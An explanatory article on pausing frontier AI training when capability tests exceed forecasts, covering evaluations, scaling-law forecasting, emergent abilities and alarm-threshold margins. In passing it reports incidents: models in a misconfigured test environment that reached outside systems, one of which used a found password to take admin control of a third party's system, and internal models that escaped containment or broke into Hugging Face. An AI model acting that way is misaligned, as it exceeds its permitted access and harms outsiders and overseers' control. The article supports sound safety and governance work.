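# Pausing AI training when capability tests exceed the forecast

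## What a capability-triggered training pause is

A capability-triggered training pause is a temporary halt in training an AI model. It begins when a test shows that the model is more capable than its developer had prepared for, and it ends when the developer's protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities. The idea concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one can take months, and the developer knows only roughly at the start what the finished model will be able to do.

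The following example of the procedure is invented and much simpler than the real cases of 2026. A developer is about to train a new model. Its older models all failed to break into a test server, so it writes down that it expects the new one to fail too and sets up its security on that basis. Halfway through training, its engineers test a copy of the unfinished model, which breaks into the server in seven out of ten attempts. The finished model will probably do better, so the developer pauses the run. It spends the next weeks securing the computers that hold the model and building monitoring that can catch a break-in while it is happening. It restarts training once both hold up against a model of this ability.

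### Training, testing and safeguards

A model's learning is stored in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. It starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text and code. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact online, and a scoring procedure rewards success, making successful behaviour more likely. The software setting in which the model works on a task is an RL environment.

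Whether a model is in pretraining or RL matters a lot for a pause. In pretraining, the model only predicts the next piece of text, but in RL it may run commands on a computer, and it gets better at finishing long jobs by itself.

During either stage, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. The procedure would be impractical without them, because they let testers work on a copy while the run waits or continues, and let a developer that stops resume later from the same point.

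A capability test gives the model tasks and measures how often it succeeds. Hacking tests usually take place in a cyber range, an isolated imitation of a computer network. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and self-proliferation (breaking out of the local environment and running copies elsewhere). It distinguishes these from a model's *propensity* to do harm, which requires different tests. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Under this rule, a developer can have good reason to pause a model's training even if the model has never misbehaved.

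Passing a capability test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or left out a tool it needed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) concludes that current tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability. Testers therefore put effort into *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do.

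*Safeguards* are measures that limit the harm a model can do. They include security against theft, monitoring of the model's actions, isolation from outside networks, and alignment work, which aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

### Why the danger begins before release

A developer worried about a model could finish training it but not sell it. This would address misuse by customers but leave several other problems unsolved.

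One is theft, which becomes possible as soon as a checkpoint exists. A thief can avoid the restrictions placed on customers. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes that if a model could help with biological weapons, its developer needs strong information security before it is safe to build the model, let alone release it.

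Companies also use their own models before anyone else does. METR argues that a developer that can't prevent its model from assisting with bioweapons should withhold it from its own staff too. A more recent worry is that staff use a new model to develop its successor. If they start on the day training ends, they may be relying on a model whose behaviour nobody has had time to study.

*OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report by 杨 for a Chinese financial news site, describes RL training and evaluation as the part of development in which advanced models gain internet access and control over software. A mistake in the set-up can then have effects outside the company, even if no customer is using the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed such a mistake in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*. During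 cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, the test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of them, an early version still working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of a third party's system. It then changed settings there and gained access to one person's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. These were tests, not training runs, but an RL environment with the same fault would expose outsiders in much the same way.

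### The proposals of 2023

The idea of tying training to test results took shape in 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues set out most of the procedure: study weaker models before a big run, try to forecast the results, test at regular intervals during the run, and delay or pause if the results are worrying enough. On 19 September Anthropic published a policy whose most notable part, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general form of such a policy: the developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Promises of this kind soon became known as *if-then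 commitments*. In the version of their paper that *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues urged the major companies to make them without waiting for regulation. The standard wording comes from Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) says roughly that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary.

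Such promises appealed largely because people could support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Those who expected dangerous capabilities soon would expect a pause soon, while those who thought the worry overblown would expect the promise to require little beyond testing. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the approach as a concrete alternative to what its author saw as nebulous calls for a pause. *Taking control* (2023) objected that voluntary commitments would let companies go on racing towards very dangerous systems, and argued that developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety. METR, though it supported the approach, also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. The critics' doubt has held up fairly well, since Anthropic softened its pause commitment in February 2026, according to Axios'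 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

### Four reasons for stopping

Press reports from 2026 use "pause" for stops that have little in common. It is useful to distinguish them by what triggered them, because the trigger largely determines what should end each one.

In the strict sense, a capability-triggered pause is one prompted by a test result above the forecast. It requires a forecast, a test and a limit, all set before the result comes in. A high score alone does not justify a pause. If the developer foresaw the score and built safeguards to match, it can continue training. It can probably also continue if the model beats the forecast but remains far from anything dangerous. The developer pauses when the model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, and resumes when that gap closes. The nearest public case is OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026,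 which followed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. The match is imperfect because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident.

**An incident** can trigger a pause after something has already gone wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a later OpenAI pause to 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups. An incident can reveal a capability that no test had picked up. 杨 reports that after OpenAI's earlier incident, in which a system under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's chief scientist admitted that it had suitable monitoring tools but had not used them because it had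 underestimated the system. But an incident is a poor substitute for a test, because the harm may come first and the developer may notice late. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in. It is also hard to tell afterwards how much was due to a strong model and how much to weak containment. The pause should last at least until the developer has found and repaired the fault.

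In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January as a precaution, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The company had raised the safety and security standard it required before training the next generation, and did not yet meet it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. A precautionary delay can end in the same way as a capability-triggered pause, when the safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Unlike a capability-triggered pause, however,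 the delay did not begin with a measurement, so outsiders can't check whether it was needed or should have come earlier.

**A period fixed in advance.** In a fixed slowdown, the developer or a law sets the length of the wait beforehand, regardless of test results. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which starts when a model that raises its highest level of capability finishes training. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found internal use to be safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days, with a regulator able to extend the period. As with measured triggers, both waits apply only to a model that is a large enough advance.

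### What a developer can stop

Pauses triggered for the same reason can differ in scope. A developer can halt a whole run, leaving the model at its last checkpoint until further notice. OpenAI's September pause went further and covered the training of its most powerful models. Halting a run prevents the model from becoming more capable, but the developer still needs to protect the existing weights.

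A narrower choice is to stop only the RL stage, or only the riskiest part of it. UA.News reports that Anthropic suspended its higher-risk RL environments and certain cybersecurity tests after its models reached outside systems. This makes more sense when the worry is what a model might do with its tools in a badly sealed environment than when the worry is theft.

A developer can stop *internal use* of a model during training or afterward. In the same weeks as its pretraining delay, Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models. A release delay alone is not a training pause, because the developer can keep making the model more capable without releasing it.

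Finally, a developer can delay the *start of the next run*, as Anthropic did with its pretraining. Other research can continue in the meantime, as smaller projects did at Anthropic. UA.News reports that Amodei thinks these would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. This is the only one of these stops that prevents the more capable weights from being created, so there is nothing new to steal or misuse. But there is also no checkpoint to test, so the developer has to decide from what it knows about weaker models and from its forecast of the untrained model.

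## Forecasting a model's capabilities before training

To forecast what an untrained model will be able to do, a developer trains much smaller models, measures them and extrapolates in two steps. The developer first uses the planned amount of computation to predict how well the new model will predict text, then uses that result to predict what the model will be able to do. The prediction about text is usually good, but the prediction about abilities, which a pause depends on, is much less reliable.

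### From compute to loss

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty over a large body of text is the model's *loss*, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14%.

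Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation, and a *scaling law* is a formula that describes the fall. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), written at DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

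The team trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and looked for the five constants that best matched the results. It published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It then trained a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

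Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and data at equal rates, so if a developer had ten times as much computation, both would grow by a factor of √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms would shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, giving a forecast loss of 1.86. This is only 0.07 lower, a drop of less than 4%, because most of the loss is E, which more computation can't reduce. The part that training can reduce would fall by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175.

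The constants are specific to one collection of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the same formula to a public web collection called C4, and its constants give a loss of about 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and data. That is 0.09 higher than the figure above, so changing the text changed the loss more than the tenfold increase in computation did. The constants are debatable even for the original collection. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published values fit it poorly.

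Describing past runs is also easier than predicting the next one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the researchers fitted it to runs that used less computation and used it to predict runs that used more, the errors grew as the gap widened.

Still, a careful developer can forecast very well. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it fitted a simple curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

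### From loss to test scores

A security team can't do much with the news that the next model will have a loss of 1.86. It needs to know whether the model will be able to break into a server. The usual method is to plot the test scores of existing models against their losses and fit an S-shaped curve:

$$S(L) = S_{\min} + \frac{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}{1 + e^{k(L - L_{\text{mid}})}}$$

S is the test score, S_min is the score a model gets by guessing, S_max is the highest possible score, L_mid is the loss at which a model scores halfway between S_min and S_max, and k is the steepness of the curve. This shape suits a test because very weak models score close to the minimum and very strong ones close to the maximum.

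As an invented example, a hacking test scored from 0 to 100% could have a steepness of 40 and a midpoint of 1.90. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would score about 18%, and the model with ten times the computation would score about 80%. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the loss, which is tiny for a loss forecast, would change the predicted score by ten percentage points.

A worse problem arises when none of the small models can do the task. Suppose they all have losses above 2.1. A curve with its midpoint at 1.90 predicts that they would score at most 0.03%, and a curve with its midpoint at 1.80 predicts even lower scores. On a test of a hundred tasks, either score would look like zero. But at a loss of 1.86, the first curve predicts a score of about 80% and the second about 7%. The small models' results fit both curves, so the developer can't use them to tell which score to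 expect. The imaginary developer whose older models had all failed to break into the test server is in this position.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, it predicted GPT-4's success rate well in most groups. The main miss was in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. That error was harmless, but a developer worried about dangerous abilities cares most about problems like the 15 that OpenAI did not try to forecast.

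The report also describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether surprises like this come from the models or the tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when performance rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities.

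Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise usually comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match or for the right multiple-choice option.

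This is only partly reassuring for someone defending a server. A break-in is all-or-nothing too, and a model that completes nine of the ten necessary steps has not broken in. The sharp rise in successful break-ins is therefore real, even if the model's ability to complete each step improves gradually. But forecasters can score the individual steps, which will show progress while the rate of complete break-ins is still zero, and extrapolate from those scores.

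Results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, and finer scoring does not entirely solve this. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. A model may raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30%, which lowers its loss, but go from passing the question to failing it because its probability for one wrong answer rises from 10% to 35%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one.

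Researchers can also get more data from models that others have already trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) pooled about a hundred public models. They found that a few underlying measures of general ability accounted for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. With every family on the same scale, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that the researchers could predict from weaker models.

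Pooling scores from different models can distort a forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that training after pretraining can shift a model's test scores a lot without any change in pretraining computation. Training on the kind of task in the test can also make scores look more predictable than they are, and make the effects of scale hard to separate from those of a model's date. The paper therefore estimates roughly the best score that models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, instead of the average. This is closer to what a developer needs when planning safeguards, which is an estimate of what the model could do after someone has trained it well for the task. An average that includes many weak attempts at such training will be too low.

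### How large the errors are

Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have become fairly accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of public models to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy and losses so far. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. However, the method needs the model's earlier scores, so it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to start one. The average can also hide a large error on a single task, which may be enough to miss a dangerous capability if that task is hacking.

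Some researchers forecast benchmark scores without forecasting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training computation and reported predictable results on several popular benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined existing data and found that scores followed a predictable line in only 39% of cases. The two results are compatible, because predictable scaling on several benchmarks does not show how often a developer will encounter one that scales unpredictably.

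How far a forecast extrapolates matters as much as the method. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by *backtesting*, which means withholding the known result of the model trained with the most computation and predicting it from models trained with less. For the models and benchmark in this experiment, the forecasts were useful when the smaller models included some within about two orders of magnitude of the target's computation. Without them, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. If this holds more widely, a developer has to use around 1% of the planned computation on its largest forecasting run, which for a frontier model is expensive but a small part of the total cost.

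*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the relative error of forecasts, which is the size of the miss divided by the true score. If a model scores 10% on a hacking test after a forecast of 5%, the relative error is 50%, but the absolute error is only five percentage points. A security team can't tell from either number alone whether its defences are still adequate.

RL adds gains that a forecast of pretraining loss cannot include. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that scores during RL also follow an S-shaped curve:

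$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

R is the score after using computation C on RL, R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and s is the steepness. The researchers left out about the first 1,500 hours of processor time in each run because this made the fits more stable. They measured success on new problems of the same kind as those in training. The method is therefore useful for planning an RL run, but these results do not show that a forecaster can predict how training on programming problems will affect a model's hacking ability.

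A curve that fits the results well may also give little information about the ceiling. For example, a model with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80%, and s and C_mid both equal to 1 scores 40% at half a unit of computation, 50% at one unit and 60% at two. A straight line that rises ten points with each doubling fits these three results perfectly, but at sixteen units the S-curve gives 76% and the line gives 90%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that both kinds of curve closely matched real training runs over the range used for fitting, and that which one better predicted later scores varied between runs and benchmarks. The paper warns against reading a fitted ceiling as the model's long-run limit.

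### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers normally keep these numbers secret. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed collection of company code, which it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The probabilities below follow from the losses if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

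| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning in text |
| Later models | below 0.8 | over 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
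| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki expects further major abilities in the range of losses in the last row, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also says it was not clear in advance that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses where they did. So OpenAI can say what loss it expects its models to reach, but not what they will be able to do at that loss. A forecaster can't draw an S-shaped curve for an ability without first thinking of a test for it.

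The series is weaker evidence that loss causes the abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that many things about the models were improving at once, so loss could fall as mathematical ability jumped without one fully explaining the other. His reading of OpenAI's graph supports this. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Between those releases, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, and nearly all of its progress came from training after pretraining. A developer that watched only the loss in those years would have seen very little progress. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell quickly again.

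OpenAI acknowledges in the essay that one weakness of perplexity as a metric is that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. It also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports a related objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate.

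Comparing models from different developers is harder still because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different collections. The C4 calculation above shows how much that can matter. Code is an especially poor measure for some models. OpenAI says testing on code would understate the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

Developers also use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose that two models are tested on the same 1,000 bytes of text and each has a total penalty of 200. If one tokenizer makes 250 tokens of the text and the other makes 200, the models' losses are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives 0.2 for both. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests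 such a measure, bits per byte, for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could compare one model with OpenAI's directly because it had the same tokenizer and permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons within OpenAI's own series may also have a problem. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that some readers suspect the graph does not correct for this.

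He also reports that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. With so little data, a few unusual files can affect the average. So can a file that was accidentally included in the training data, which would make the model look better at predicting text than it is.

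OpenAI also concedes that it does not know how predictable its code is, so it cannot tell how much of the remaining loss is E, the part that no model could remove. If E were 0.5 for this collection, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the reducible loss. If E were 0.65, the same step would remove 64%. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this floor, so a forecaster who sees the curve flatten could relax when more caution is needed.

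These weaknesses matter more for Pachocki's proposal, in which developers would agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, than for a company tracking its own models. With the same tokenizer and data, a falling loss is a decent reason to expect new abilities and look for them, but it can't replace the tests.

### Why trends go stale

Every forecast so far assumes that the relationship in the old data will hold for the next model. Better algorithms and data change that relationship. In Hoffmann's formula, they change the constants, so a new model reaches a lower loss than an old one with the same N and D. Forecasters try to account for this with *effective compute*, which counts improvements in method as additional computation. For example, a technique that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles a run's effective compute. But the forecaster then needs to know how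 fast methods will improve, and this rate can change too.

Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster since October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the models' scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

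If capabilities improve at 1.9 times the old rate, a developer will take a little over six months to reach the level it had forecast for a year ahead. Safeguards scheduled by the old trend would be nearly six months late.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. That would make forecasting harder, because each model may change how fast the next one improves. A forecast based only on planned computation would also have missed most of the change.

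The confidence interval does not capture all of the uncertainty in the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index consists of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others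 go faster.

Even so, the finding surprised experienced people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasting is difficult partly because the newest models are not public. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that the company had not released. A developer has an advantage over outside forecasters if it updates its trend with its own unreleased models.

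An earlier warning came from METR's measurements of *time horizons*, the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. In the original trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, puts the doubling time for newer models at about three and a half months. Over a year, the old trend predicts growth of about 3.3 times and the new one about ten times. The post acknowledges that METR's choice of tasks could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that more frequent releases can also look like faster progress if a forecaster carries each record forward until the next one, and it checks its results against several ways of selecting the data.

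### What a usable forecast records

A test can contradict a forecast only if the developer wrote the forecast down beforehand in enough detail. "The next model will be somewhat better at hacking" is too vague, because almost every result is compatible with it.

The developer begins a forecast by specifying the test's tasks, version and scoring rule, including whether a model gets credit for completing part of a break-in. For example, the forecast might cover forty servers in a particular cyber range, with a separate score for the number of steps completed. If the developer later swaps in harder servers, it can no longer use a low score to check the forecast.

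The developer then gives the expected score and an interval around it. For example, it might expect the finished model to break into 15% of the servers, with a 90% interval of 5% to 35%. Backtesting is a sensible way to choose the interval's width because it shows how far off the same method would have been on previous models. If none of the small models can do the task, the interval has to be very wide, as the two curves with different midpoints showed. A narrow interval around zero would then reflect only the developer's assumption that the midpoint is late.

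The record also needs the elicitation method: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the time limit and any extra training for the test. A model that gets into a server on 7% of independent attempts will get into about half of the servers if it has ten attempts at each instead of one. Its score will then be well above the forecast interval even though the model hasn't improved. As the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 illustrates, a forecast for a pretrained model also doesn't apply to that model after RL has taught it to reason and use a computer.

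Finally, the developer dates the forecast and states which checkpoint it covers, how much effective compute that checkpoint will have used, and which models the trend is based on. OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended, which was early enough to test the method, but a developer that has to build safeguards in time needs its forecast before training starts. Later readers can also use the date to see how old the trend is. If the developer has since built a stronger internal model, or methods have started to improve faster, it should add a new forecast and keep the old one beside it, so that nobody can raise the forecast unnoticed to match the result.

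## Setting thresholds, safety margins and test dates in advance

Before training starts, a developer should set a capability threshold, choose a test that can show a model approaching it, and schedule the test. A forecast gives only the expected score, so the developer has to decide separately which score would be cause for concern. Once an expensive run is under way, the people judging a bad result will have strong reasons to find it acceptable.

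### From a danger to an alarm score

Karnofsky uses the word *tripwire* for an ability that would call for strong and possibly burdensome safeguards. He chooses tripwires by starting from possible harms rather than existing tests. There should be a plausible account of how a model with the ability would endanger society if its developer released it widely without special protection. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. Protection should be hard to build, since easy measures don't need an advance commitment. The ability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon.

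He proposes six candidates as a starting point for debate. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery and exploitation of valuable unknown vulnerabilities. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

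A developer can't directly observe whether a checkpoint would "greatly strengthen a state's cyber operations". Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and base a decision on. For weapons advice, an amateur guided by the model might attempt a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Success would be strong evidence that the model had reached the tripwire. Such a test is too slow and expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, so designers of cheaper tests should choose tasks such that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

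This reasoning works in only one direction. A model that can't answer written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to coach an amateur through the work, but one that answers them all may still coach poorly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, therefore uses easy-to-run tasks to rule abilities out. To rule out an ability, the model has to fail the tasks even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, including extra training.

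Anthropic has already run into the limits of this method. When it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A developer that waits for its model to pass the quick tests before commissioning a long trial is therefore likely to get the answer too late.

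METR's template asks developers to publish two scores for a test. The *early warning threshold* is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The difference between the two scores is the test's safety margin.

### How wide the margin has to be

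The developer has to set the alarm at a measured level of ability below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The gap has to be large enough to allow for tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability, for growth in ability between tests, and for further growth while the developer builds safeguards.

If testers bring out only a fraction u of what the model can do, a model that measures A really has an ability of A/u. A model that scores just under A on one test also goes on improving until the next test, G months later. If training continues after the alarm, the model improves for another S months while engineers build the safeguards. With an ability that doubles every T months, the model will just reach the dangerous level as the safeguards are ready if

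$$\frac{A}{u}\times 2^{(G+S)/T} = D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = u\,D\times 2^{-(G+S)/T}$$

As an invented example, suppose that ability doubles every four months, safeguards take four months to build, and tests may understate ability by half. If the developer could test continuously, G would be zero and the alarm would belong at a quarter of the dangerous level. One halving allows for the hidden ability and the other for the doubling during construction. Gaps between tests push the alarm lower:

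| Time between tests | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | 25% |
| 1 month | 21% |
| 2 months | 18% |
| 4 months | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 9% |

Time spent running the tests and interpreting the results counts towards the gap. METR's template gives a developer four weeks from the start of testing to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. A developer that can't confirm this in time has to halt frontier development until it can.

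The formula only makes sense on a scale where "half the ability" means something, such as time horizons. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking jobs that take a skilled person 16 hours, the alarm should be set at four hours with continuous testing and at two hours with a test every four months. Halving a percentage score does not halve the ability, because a small improvement can take a model from 20% to 80% in the steep part of the S-shaped curve. For tests scored in percentages, the developer first has to find the alarm level on the ability scale and then work out what score a model at that level would get.

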